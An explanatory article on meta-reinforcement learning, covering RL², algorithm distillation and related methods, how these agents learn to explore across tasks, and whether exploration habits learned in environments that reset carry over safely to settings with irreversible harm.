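# Meta-learned in-context reinforcement learning and the inheritance of exploration strategies

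## What does it mean for an agent to learn how to explore?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Most agents learn a single task slowly, through a very large number of small changes to the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into actions). Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains one agent on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones.

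Some of the resulting agents can learn a new task with their weights fixed. The network chooses each action based on a record of its past actions and rewards, so the agent improves as the record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this in-context reinforcement learning. Well-known examples include RL², algorithm distillation and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA). *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the development from RL² to AdA.

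An agent of this sort has to gather information before it can do well. Nobody specifies how it should do this, so it learns a method in training. It uses that method in every later setting, including settings where the effects of a failed experiment can't be undone.

### A robot in a dark room

Dark Room, one of the test problems in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), is small enough to work through by hand. The agent can be pictured as a robot that starts at the centre of a floor of 9 by 9 squares, one of which is the goal. The robot cannot see the goal and senses only its own coordinates. On each step it moves left, right, up or down, or stays where it is. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal square and 0 otherwise, and after 20 steps it goes back to the centre. Researchers still use this toy problem. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*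 (2026) has a 10 by 10 version, with 80 goal positions for training and 20 held back for testing.

The robot's square is its *state*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose among the five actions, given what it has observed. One run of 20 steps is an *episode*, and the return to the centre is the *reset*. Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for the reward. Dark Room adds a complication because the observations never include the goal's position, so the robot can only infer it from the reward.

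Until the robot finds the goal, every step is a search, and once it has found the goal, it should clearly stay there. The choice is harder when an agent has found something good but might find something better. It can act on what it has found so far, which is called *exploitation*, or act to find out more, which is called *exploration*. A step spent on one usually can't be used for the other.

The simplest version of this conflict is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") whose chances of paying out are unknown. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of playing 50 arms over 500 pulls. Random pulls earned about 250 points on average. A greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best estimate so far, earned 403. That was about an eighth less than the 464 earned by the Gittins index, a classical method that also takes into account the value of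 what a pull may reveal.

### Written rules and learned ones

Researchers have long written exploration rules by hand, and Duan and colleagues list the standard ones for bandits. The ε-greedy rule usually takes the arm with the highest estimated reward, but with a small probability ε it takes a random arm. UCB1 is optimistic about arms it has rarely tried. It adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the bonus shrinks as the arm is pulled more often. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over how good each arm is, draws one guess from it, and acts as though the guess were true.

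In the dark room, these rules would produce different walks. A robot that moves at random keeps recrossing the same squares near the centre. An optimistic robot treats unvisited squares as promising and heads for them. Thompson sampling sends the robot by the shortest route to a square where the goal might be and, if nothing is there, to another that may lie on the opposite side. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this zigzag slows the search in a similar gridworld with 15 steps per episode. Thompson sampling took six episodes to match a robot that was given the goal's position at the start. An ideal systematic search matched that robot from the second episode, and the paper's own trained agent, whose search nobody had programmed, did so from the third.

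An agent learns its exploration rule from a *task distribution*, the set of training tasks and how often each is drawn. In the simplest case, the agent searches for a goal, training reinforces whatever behavior earned reward, and the process repeats with the goal in a different place. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this approach, reinforcement pretraining, from supervised pretraining, in which the network imitates an existing learning algorithm. RL² and AdA use reinforcement pretraining, while algorithm distillation uses supervised pretraining.

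On either route, the exploration strategy an agent learns depends on its training tasks. Suppose the goal always lay along the north wall during training. A well-trained robot would go north at once and search along the wall, and in those rooms it would beat any general-purpose rule. If the goal were in the south, the same habit would waste the episode. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a general trade-off in which the agent needs less experience of each new task but far more experience during training, and loses some generality afterwards.

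### Two loops, and a word with two meanings

Meta-training involves learning at two speeds. The slow *outer loop* changes the weights over many tasks. The fast *inner loop* is the learning within one task, which the trained agent does in its memory. For RL², that memory is the hidden state of a recurrent network, a list of numbers that the network rewrites at every step. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that has to work in different kitchens, each with the pots and spices in different cupboards. The outer loop runs over many training kitchens, and the inner loop is what the robot does when it first arrives in a customer's kitchen.

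The inner loop needs time to work, so designers usually give the agent several episodes on the same task. The environment resets between episodes, but the agent keeps its memory. Beck and colleagues call this series of episodes a *lifetime*. In the dark room, a lifetime of ten episodes means ten runs with the goal in the same place, so a robot that finds it in the third run can walk straight there in the fourth. When the lifetime ends, the memory resets and the goal moves.

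The original papers use the word "trial" differently. Duan and colleagues use it for the whole series of runs, but DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, use it for a single run and call the series an "episode". They acknowledge the reversal in a footnote and explain that their usage fits research on human behaviour.

| | Duan and colleagues (RL²) | Adaptive Agents Team (AdA) | Beck and colleagues |
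|---|---|---|---|
| One run, from starting state to end | episode | trial | episode |
| All runs on one task, with memory kept | trial | episode | lifetime, or trial |

From here on, "episode" means the single run and "lifetime" the series.

Designers also have to decide which part of an agent's lifetime counts toward its score. Some count reward from the first step, while others grant a free exploration period of one or more early episodes and count only the reward that comes later. This choice shapes the strategy that training produces. Beck and colleagues note that a free period "enables more risk-taking". A disastrous first episode doesn't lower the agent's score under that objective, provided the later ones go well.

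### Why a good learner gives up reward for information

Bayesian reinforcement learning gives an exact account of how an ideal robot would divide its lifetime between searching and collecting. The robot starts from a *prior*, a probability for each task it might be facing, and revises the probabilities after every step. Dark Room has 80 squares besides the centre. If the goal is equally likely to be on any of them, each starts at 1/80, and after one empty square the other 79 stand at 1/79 each. The *Bayes-adaptive policy* is the policy that earns the most expected reward over the whole lifetime, given that prior. In the notation of Zintgraf and colleagues, slightly simplified:

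$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^{+}-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here *M* is the task, drawn from the distribution *p(M)*; *r* is the reward after each step; *H*⁺ is the number of steps in the lifetime; and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The policy π may use everything observed so far. The expectation averages over tasks and the random events within each, because the agent cannot tell at the start which task it is in.

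Zintgraf and colleagues stress that the formula's solution explores only to the extent that exploring raises the expected reward before time runs out. The formula has no term that rewards curiosity for its own sake.

A small change to the dark room shows this numerically. Suppose the centre square gives a guaranteed reward of 0.3 per step, while the hidden goal still gives 1. In a lifetime of a single episode, a robot that never moves collects 20 × 0.3 = 6. A robot that spirals outwards visits 20 new squares, so it has a 20 in 80 chance of finding the goal, often late in the episode. It collects about 2.6 on average, so the robot should stay at the centre.

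If the lifetime is ten episodes, staying at the centre earns 60 points. A robot earns more than 80 on average if it follows the spiral in the first episode, then goes to the goal in later episodes if it found it and stays at the centre if it did not. This strategy loses about 3.4 points in the first episode but ends more than 20 points ahead. The only difference between the two cases is the time left, since the prior and the rewards are the same.

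An agent can gather information without moving around. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) imagine an agent that must cross unknown terrain in the dark and lights a torch before it picks a direction. Lighting the torch is a *probe*, an action taken mainly for the information it reveals. Their analysis favours probing early, assuming that the agent has a complete list of the possible tasks and that some observable difference separates each pair. Under these assumptions, a method that first identifies the task and then commits to the best policy for it comes close to the best possible guarantee. The analysis also assumes that the agent can reach every state within an episode and that every episode starts from the same place, so no probe does lasting harm.

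Computing the exact Bayes-adaptive policy is infeasible for all but the smallest problems, so trained agents can at best approximate it, and it is unclear how closely they follow any Bayesian ideal. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network that learns to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. In theory, with unlimited training data and a sufficiently expressive network, it should behave like Thompson sampling. The order in which a bandit's rewards arrive carries no information, so shuffling the record should not change a Bayesian agent's choices. Shuffling did change the transformer's choices, even when it performed about as well as Thompson sampling. The test covers only one family of agents, in bandits, and Thompson sampling is a cruder ideal than the Bayes-adaptive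 policy. Still, the result is a reason to treat the Bayes-adaptive policy as a standard for comparison, and to be wary of inferring from good scores on familiar tasks that an agent would follow it elsewhere.

### When an experiment does lasting harm

In the dark room, a bad experiment wastes a step at worst. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) consider agents that risk more than that. An agent learns by trying actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and outside a video game some of those actions do more harm than any lesson is worth. A badly chosen one may "destroy the agent or trap it in states it can't get out of". The safe exploration problem is how to permit useful experiments while preventing disastrous ones. In the paper's example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet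 mop in an electrical outlet.

The usual hand-written rules don't help with this. Random exploration ignores danger, and optimism draws the agent towards whatever it has not yet tried, including electrical outlets. Engineers can add safeguards, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but only against failures they can list in advance. Amodei and colleagues also warn that a strategy which follows one coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions. Systematic exploration may well complete a long dangerous sequence that random actions seldom would, and meta-RL tends to reward systematic exploration.

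Meta-learning could also be part of the remedy. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. They point out that even a little prior knowledge helps a lot. For example, someone curious about tigers knows to buy a book about them rather than a tiger. Beck and colleagues likewise consider meta-RL a natural fit for safety-critical settings, because the agent can do its clumsy early learning in a laboratory or a simulator. Both approaches will work only if the training tasks contain the relevant dangers and heavily penalize the agent for running into them.

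How much reward an agent loses to a danger in training depends heavily on resets. Suppose the dark room has a pit too deep for the robot to climb out of. With resets, the pit is a *dead end*. The robot cannot reach the goal in that episode, but it starts the next one back at the centre and remembers where the pit is. In a lifetime of ten episodes, a fall loses it at most 20 of a possible 200 points. Without resets, the lifetime is a single stretch of 200 steps and the same pit is a *trap*, a state from which the loss is permanent. If the robot falls in on the first step, it loses all the points it could have earned.

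AdA's training world has dead ends in this sense. The Adaptive Agents Team describe tasks in which objects disappear when the agent brings the wrong pair together and reappear at the next reset.

An agent can keep operating after it falls into a trap. A cleaning robot that ruins the wiring in one room can still earn reward in the next. If the damage does not affect the reward, even the Bayes-adaptive policy gives it no weight.

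### The question of inheritance

RL², algorithm distillation and AdA all train agents in environments that reset, but a user may one day deploy such an agent in an environment that doesn't. During training, falling into a pit may have been a low-risk way to learn the map, because the environment would reset afterwards. *Inheritance* means that an exploration strategy from training persists in a new setting, and it raises two questions that need different evidence.

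The first question is whether the strategy persists. Beck and colleagues note that the tasks an agent meets after training may differ from those it trained on, and may even lie outside their range. An orderly search could survive that change intact or break down into aimless movement. The second question is whether the strategy does harm where it persists. Visiting every square is harmless in an empty room but reckless on a building site with open shafts. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, since an agent might keep its whole strategy and damage nothing, or lose it and still fall into a shaft.

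## How does RL² learn to explore from reward alone?

For RL², Duan and colleagues trained a network to earn reward on a long series of unfamiliar tasks, without giving it an exploration rule. The network began to explore because exploring earned it more reward. RL² is short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", where the slow algorithm is the outer loop and the fast one is the inner loop.

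### One lifetime, step by step

Training starts by drawing a task, such as a dark room with the goal on a new square, from the task distribution. The agent then plays a fixed number of episodes on that task. The designers only need a way to draw from the distribution, not a formula for it.

At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward, and a flag that is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It combines these with its hidden state to compute a new hidden state and a probability for each action, then samples the next action from those probabilities.

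Most agents receive only the state as input. RL² also needs the previous action, reward and termination flag because the state doesn't reveal the task. For example, a robot's coordinates don't reveal its goal. The flag lets the network distinguish a reset from an effect of its last action.

The hidden state lasts for the whole lifetime and then resets. Duan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the hidden state is kept at each step. They also tried designs that wipe part of the hidden state each episode, but found no improvement.

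After a batch of lifetimes, the outer loop adjusts the weights. Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization, a general-purpose algorithm that makes an action more likely if more reward than expected came after it, and that limits how far the policy can move in one update. RL² counts the reward after an action through the end of the lifetime, across all the resets in between, and this long horizon is what matters for exploration.

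### Why reward over a lifetime produces exploration

Suppose the robot in the dark room happens to wander outwards in its first episode and steps on the goal near the end, so it earns little in that episode. If it then uses even part of what it found, it earns much more in the next nine. The outer loop adds up all this reward and makes the outward walk more likely in future lifetimes. Over many rooms, walks that cover new squares earn more total reward than walks that retrace old ones, and the search becomes more orderly.

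Learning to explore here depends on the goal moving and the memory persisting across resets. If the goal never moved, the weights could store its position and the agent would have nothing to search for. If the memory were wiped at every reset, a discovery in the first episode could not help in the second, so searching would be worthwhile only if it raised total reward within 20 steps.

Duan and colleagues write that as long as different tasks call for different strategies, the agent is "forced to integrate all the information it has received". The objective does reward this, because it is the same objective that the Bayes-adaptive policy maximizes, with the task distribution as the prior. But an actual training run may stop well short of that optimum.

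Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at the same idea independently in the same month. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), they called it deep meta-reinforcement learning and tested it in seven small experiments. They emphasize that the learned algorithm is fitted to the structure of the training tasks and can differ in arbitrary ways from the algorithm that trained it. An engineer therefore can't learn how the agent will explore by reading the outer loop's code.

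### Bandits, random tasks and mazes

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandits. They drew each arm's chance of paying out uniformly between 0 and 1, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits. They gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins index the true distribution, and tuned UCB1's settings separately for each row of the results table.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
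|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The row with 50 arms and 10 pulls shows how well RL² fits its strategy to the time available. Thompson sampling barely beats random play there. With dozens of untried arms, one of its random guesses is nearly always close to 1, so it keeps jumping to something new. RL² earned 6.8, the best result in the row. (The classical methods aim at long-run performance, so there is some room to beat them over short runs.)

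With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² fell about 5% short of the Gittins index. To test whether the network's capacity or its training was responsible, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded play by the Gittins index. The imitator matched the index on new bandits, so the outer loop had failed to find a better strategy that the network could represent. The discount may have contributed, though the experiment does not isolate its effect. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 pulls away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one, which makes long searches look less worthwhile than they are.

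Bandits have no sequence of states to navigate, so the second test used small random Markov decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. Each episode lasted 10 steps and began in the same state. The comparison methods included posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to such tasks, and several optimistic algorithms. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best of the other methods and 138.1 for posterior sampling. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned less than an optimistic form of posterior sampling, 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9.

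Duan and colleagues think RL² did best in the short lifetimes because it started exploiting sooner. Ten episodes give 100 steps, and there are 50 combinations of state and action, so an agent can try each combination only about twice, which is too few tries to work out how the task behaves. An agent trained for this lifetime can learn to settle for a decent policy instead. In the longer lifetimes, the outer loop again seems to have limited RL²'s performance.

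In the last test, the agent navigated mazes using first-person images. It earned 1 for reaching a target, lost 0.04 on every step and lost 0.001 for hitting a wall. Training used 1,000 small mazes with two episodes in each, and testing used 1,000 others. In the small test mazes, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, and the agent reached the target more than 99% of the time. In mazes larger than those used in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8.

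The maze agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again in the second episode. When Duan and colleagues let it continue for five episodes, it got no better after the second, and its paths in the small mazes lengthened to about 43 steps. Results varied greatly between training runs, and these figures come from the best one.

None of these tasks required RL² to explore cautiously. A bandit has no state that a bad action could damage. In the random tasks, the researchers drew the transition probabilities so that practically every state could be reached from every other. In the maze, the penalty for hitting a wall was a fortieth of the penalty for taking a step. The experiments show that reward alone can produce an efficient search, but they give no evidence about how a search learned this way would handle danger.

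### How close the result comes to the Bayesian ideal

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared networks like RL² with Bayes-optimal agents. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps and small enough that the optimal behaviour could be computed. They trained ten networks on each task. Because several policies can be equally good in a bandit, they measured the difference in reward between the network and the optimal agent, and found the two "virtually indistinguishable". The training runs differed early on and then converged on the same behaviour.

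To play optimally on a bandit whose arms either pay out or don't, an agent needs to remember only how many times each arm has paid out and how many times it hasn't. Mikulik and colleagues also trained a second network to translate between these counts and the first network's hidden state. Translating the hidden state into counts worked well, so the first network was tracking the right quantities. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the first network remembers more than it needs to. For example, the best prediction is the same after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the two sequences may leave the network in different hidden states.

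This leftover information fits with the shuffling test by Chen and colleagues, in which an irrelevant change of order altered a transformer's choices.

VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, trains the network on prediction as well as reward. An encoder reads the history and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that represents the task. It is trained with a decoder that uses the list to reconstruct the states and rewards of the whole lifetime, including those still to come. The policy receives the current state and the distribution, so it can act differently when the task is uncertain. The decoder is not needed after training.

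VariBAD represents its belief about the task explicitly, so in the gridworld where its search was close to ideal, Zintgraf and colleagues could also plot which squares the agent still treated as possible goal locations. RL² keeps any such belief mixed in with everything else in its hidden state.

The evidence for near-Bayesian exploration comes from small problems. According to Mikulik and colleagues, the network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must converge to it. Both conditions held with two arms and 20 pulls, but with 50 arms and 500 pulls, training did not converge to the optimal policy even though the network could represent it. Calling a large trained agent "Bayes-adaptive" therefore assumes that its training converged.

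### The price of a bad first episode

RL² counts reward from the first step, while some other methods grant free exploration episodes. A single formula covers both:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i\right]$$

Here *G*ᵢ is the reward the agent collects in episode *i* of *n*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the designers give that episode. Ignoring discounting, RL² sets every weight to 1. A large loss in the first episode then lowers the score by its full amount, so exploration that risks such a loss has to make up for it with more reward later. If the early episodes don't count toward the score, their weights are 0.

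*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduces E-RL², a version of RL² that labels some of the episodes in each lifetime as exploratory. The network still receives the rewards from those episodes as inputs, because they carry information about the task. But when the outer loop computes the score, it replaces those rewards, including any penalties, with zeros.

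"Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning" tests E-RL² and plain RL² in Krazy World, a gridworld whose rules change with every task. Some squares give a reward, some are ice that the agent slides across, some need a key, and some kill the agent and end the episode. The colours of the squares and the effects of the controls can change too, so the agent has to work out what everything does. The agent had three exploratory episodes, and its score came from the fourth and fifth. E-RL² had the best final results. Plain RL² did relatively poorly, and its paths showed that it found one goal square and then stopped exploring.

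One of their measures of good exploration was the number of times the agent died. They write that an efficient agent should step on a death square "exactly once and then avoid it", so zero deaths was not the ideal. This makes sense in Krazy World, because after dying the agent starts a new episode knowing which colour kills. In an environment without resets, stepping on a death square even once would end the agent's learning for good.

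Free episodes also have a drawback. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that ignoring early rewards makes the training signal sparser, although it can help when pursuing immediate reward would prevent exploration that leads to reward later. Under E-RL², the outer loop can evaluate an exploratory action only by the rewards the agent earns after the free episodes.

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan et al., 2020) illustrates the resulting deadlock with a robot chef in a new kitchen. The robot can learn to cook only if it can find the ingredients, but finding them is useful only if it can already cook. Early in training it can do neither, so even a good search leads to a bad meal, and the outer loop makes the robot less likely to search that way again.

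Their method, DREAM, breaks the deadlock by training two policies on different signals. During training, each kitchen has an identification number. The exploitation policy receives a compressed code, *z*, computed from that number, so it can learn to cook without searching for anything. The compression discards whatever the cook doesn't need, such as the colour of the walls. The exploration policy then learns to behave so that a decoder can recover *z* from its observations. Its reward for each step is the information gained:

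$$r^{\text{explore}}_t = \log \frac{q(z \mid \tau_{:t+1})}{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})} - c$$

Here *q*(*z* | τ₍:t₎) is the probability that the decoder gives to the right code after *t* steps, and *c* is a small penalty that discourages delay. The full formula averages over the possible codes. The formula leaves out the task's own reward, so a step that breaks a plate and reveals where the flour is scores as highly as one that opens a cupboard and reveals the same thing.

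Liu and colleagues compared the methods in a gridworld where coloured buses take the agent to destinations that change from task to task. The agent had one free episode to explore and then had to reach a goal. DREAM learned to ride the useful buses and ignore the others. When the researchers added a map of the destinations, DREAM learned to go and read it. E-RL² scored no better than an agent that walked to the goal without exploring. The free episode removed the penalty for exploring, but that wasn't enough because E-RL² still had no signal for which information was useful.

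DREAM does not have this advantage in every environment. *MAMBA* (2024) tested DREAM in a different environment made of several rooms, where it learned nothing useful while VariBAD and others did well. Badly chosen settings may explain the failure.

Liu and colleagues also prove that DREAM's two objectives together yield the highest possible reward, given enough data and suitable networks. The proof assumes that every task is ergodic, which ordinarily means that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so a trap breaks the assumption. They note that extra exploration episodes could replace this assumption, but that would require more resets. In their experiments, DREAM also performed near-optimally in some non-ergodic tasks, though the agent still started afresh after each episode.

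### When exploring costs reward at first

RL² trains agents on total reward, including any they lose while exploring, so it discourages exploratory actions that lose a lot of reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that this pressure can be too strong. On some simple tasks, agents trained on total reward stop exploring altogether, even though exploring would have led to far more reward.

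RL² fails to learn to explore when exploring loses reward at first and raises total reward only if the agent then reliably uses what it learns. An untrained network can't do this, because even after finding a good arm it switches to others. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward early in training, and the outer loop trains the agent not to explore. The agent then never gets the information it needs to practise exploiting, so longer training does not help.

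Norman and Clune's first example is a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average 0, but some are much better. Over 100 pulls, four of five RL² agents learned to pull the safe arm every time, for a total of exactly 50, while Thompson sampling averaged 123. When the researchers cut the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² explored about as well as the classical methods. The two versions differed only in how much reward an agent had to give up to try the other arms, which were equally unknown in both.

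In the second example, a variation on the dark room, the robot can step on hidden squares worth from −4 to 2 points, and each square counts once per episode. Stepping on a new one loses the robot 1 point on average. A third of the squares are positive, and those are worth 1 point on average, so a robot that returns to the good ones and avoids the bad ones breaks even after about three further episodes. Lifetimes lasted ten episodes, so exploring was worthwhile. RL² and VariBAD rarely moved and earned 0.2 points on average. In versions without negative squares, both moved about and did reasonably well.

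The third example is a maze with three visible objects, each worth 1 point with 30% probability and −1 otherwise. All five RL² agents and all five VariBAD agents learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly 0. HyperX, a method that adds a temporary bonus for unfamiliar states during training, averaged 0.07.

Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploitation policy learns from episodes that match or beat the best return so far. The exploration policy learns from episodes after which the exploitation policy does better than before, regardless of how much reward the exploratory episode earned. Once both are trained, a search over new tasks picks the number of exploratory episodes that gives the highest total reward. First-Explore earned about 128 points in the bandit, 2.0 in the treasure rooms and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect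 play would average at most 0.64.

In First-Explore, losses from exploring therefore affect how many episodes the agent spends exploring, but not how it explores within them. If an exploratory policy breaks something to learn a little more, the final search can reduce the number of exploratory episodes but can't make the policy more careful.

Norman and Clune acknowledge this danger with the example of a chef robot that tries a new recipe in a real home and makes mistakes that endanger people or damage the kitchen, "despite negative rewards telling it not to". They suggest adding a safety penalty when training the exploration policy, but did not test the idea. They argue that if this worked, the agent could be safer than an ordinary learner because it would already be inclined to avoid dangerous actions in each new kitchen.

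The motionless RL² agents stayed still because training had got stuck, not because exploring was dangerous. They avoided every probe that lowered reward at first, even those well worth making. Exploring scored higher under the objective in all three examples. A better outer loop would bring the exploration back, so developers should not count on this kind of timidity as a safeguard.

### Memory-based meta-RL in 2026

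RL² is still used as a baseline and a template. Hoppmann and Scholz treat it as the first landmark among meta-learners that adapt through memory. Later work has changed its memory more than its basic method.

A recurrent network must compress its whole history into one hidden state, so it may lose details that matter later. A transformer can look back at individual past steps, but the computation this requires grows with the square of the history's length. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) seek a compromise in *METTA*. Their agent receives the same inputs as RL² and stores each episode in a small neural model, which it adjusts by gradient steps during the episode. It keeps a short summary of every finished episode and retrieves the relevant ones later. The rest of the network stays fixed after training. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, METTA succeeded more than half the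 time on kinds of task it had not seen in training. In mazes with reward only at the goal, it explored new areas from one episode to the next and repeated fewer of its earlier paths.

The supply of training tasks is a harder limit. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most research still uses toy problems because large collections of varied tasks are difficult to build. AdA is a rare exception. In their gridworld experiments with a variant of RL², the agent handled new tasks well only after training on a wide range of both layouts and reward functions. They expect that layouts will become easy to generate but good reward functions will not.

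Both ways of scoring a lifetime are still in use. Grigsby and colleagues write that the agent can "explore without consequence" in the unscored episodes.

MetaBFM combines meta-RL with an agent that learns to pursue many possible goals without being given rewards for them. It also adds an explicit bonus for reaching states that are new within the lifetime and for observations that its model predicted badly. The user can change the balance between exploring and exploiting after training. RL² has no such control, because its tendency to explore is encoded in its weights.

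## How does algorithm distillation copy another learner's exploration?

RL² learns to explore because exploring earns reward. Algorithm distillation instead trains a network to imitate the recorded learning history of a learner that already explores, even if poorly. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, by Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced the method.

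### Recording a novice

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm training in a single dark room at first moves more or less at random. Over many episodes it reaches the goal more often, until it walks straight there. Researchers usually keep only the final policy. Laskin and colleagues kept the whole learning history, meaning every observation, action and reward from the first episode to the last. The source algorithm learns each task from scratch, so every history includes its progress from beginner to expert.

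A transformer then learns to predict each action in a history from everything before it. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_{\theta}\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here *n* indexes the histories and *t* the steps within each one. The source took action *a* after observing *o*, *h* is the history up to that point, and *P*θ is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to that action. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to the actions the source took. Rewards enter only as part of *h*, so the network is trained to predict the source's good and bad actions alike.

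The agent improves within its context because it was trained on histories in which a learner improves. If the last few episodes show a learner that has just begun to find the goal, the best prediction of its next action is what a slightly better learner would do. On a new task, the network's own actions fill the history, so each prediction of a slightly better learner becomes part of the evidence for the next prediction.

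This works only if the network's context, the history it can process at once, covers more than one episode. The source's policy hardly changes within a 20-step episode, so a network given only those steps could learn to copy a policy but would have no example of one improving. Its context would also no longer include where it found the goal in the previous episode.

### Four places to search

Laskin and colleagues chose environments where the agent can't tell the task from what it sees and has to find out by trying.

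| Environment | Space | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 9 by 9 squares | 1 for every step on the goal |
| Dark Room (Hard) | 17 by 17 squares | 1, once, for reaching the goal |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 9 by 9 squares | 1 for finding an invisible key, then 1 for opening an invisible door |
| Watermaze | 3D pool, seen in first-person images | 1 for reaching a hidden platform |

The dark-room data consisted of 2,000 histories from A3C, an algorithm that runs many copies of the agent in parallel, in this case 100. The Watermaze data consisted of 4,000 histories from a version of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, run with 16 copies of the agent.

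The trained network improved from episode to episode in all four environments. In the dark rooms it matched the final performance of an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13%. The network had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door in Key-to-Door, but it did nearly as well as possible on the rest.

Algorithm distillation needed a variety of training tasks. In a separate test on Key-to-Door, networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer learned nothing from trial and error in new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best.

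### Why expert runs are not enough

Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of network, with the same long context, on histories that contained only expert runs. In Dark Room, its hard version and Watermaze, the resulting agent's performance stayed flat or got worse over time.

An expert already knows where the goal is, so it never searches, and an agent that imitates it has no example of what to do when the goal's location is unknown. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, adds that every expert episode ends in success, so the network never has to respond to a missing reward. The post suggests that such an agent may pick some goal from its training data and keep walking there. The expert imitator improved slightly only in Key-to-Door, which is consistent with this account because the agent starts each episode there on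 a random square, sometimes close to the key.

The two kinds of agent also responded differently when the researchers filled their contexts with part of a history from a new dark room, taken from various stages of the source's learning. The expert imitator roughly maintained the performance it was shown. The distilled agent improved from there until it was near-optimal, and it got there sooner when the starting performance was higher.

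A learner's early mistakes are useful training data because they show the network how the learner behaves before it can solve the task, and how its behaviour changes when it receives reward.

### Copying the learner at a faster pace

Laskin and colleagues varied the length of the context and found that it had to span two to four episodes for the agent to learn near-optimally. The first signs of improvement appeared when the context was about one episode long, so that it still held most of the previous episode at the start of a new one.

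The distilled agent learned in far fewer steps than its source, though the source's final performance was slightly higher. Part of this gain in efficiency comes from how the source's parallel training was recorded. A hundred copies of A3C train the same policy, but each copy's experience is saved as a separate history. The policy seems to improve quickly in any one history because that history omits the experience of the other 99 copies.

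Skipping episodes has a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers trained A3C with a single copy on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, then kept every tenth episode. Each episode in the shortened histories therefore reflects about ten more episodes of learning than the one before it. The network learned to improve at that pace, much faster than A3C itself.

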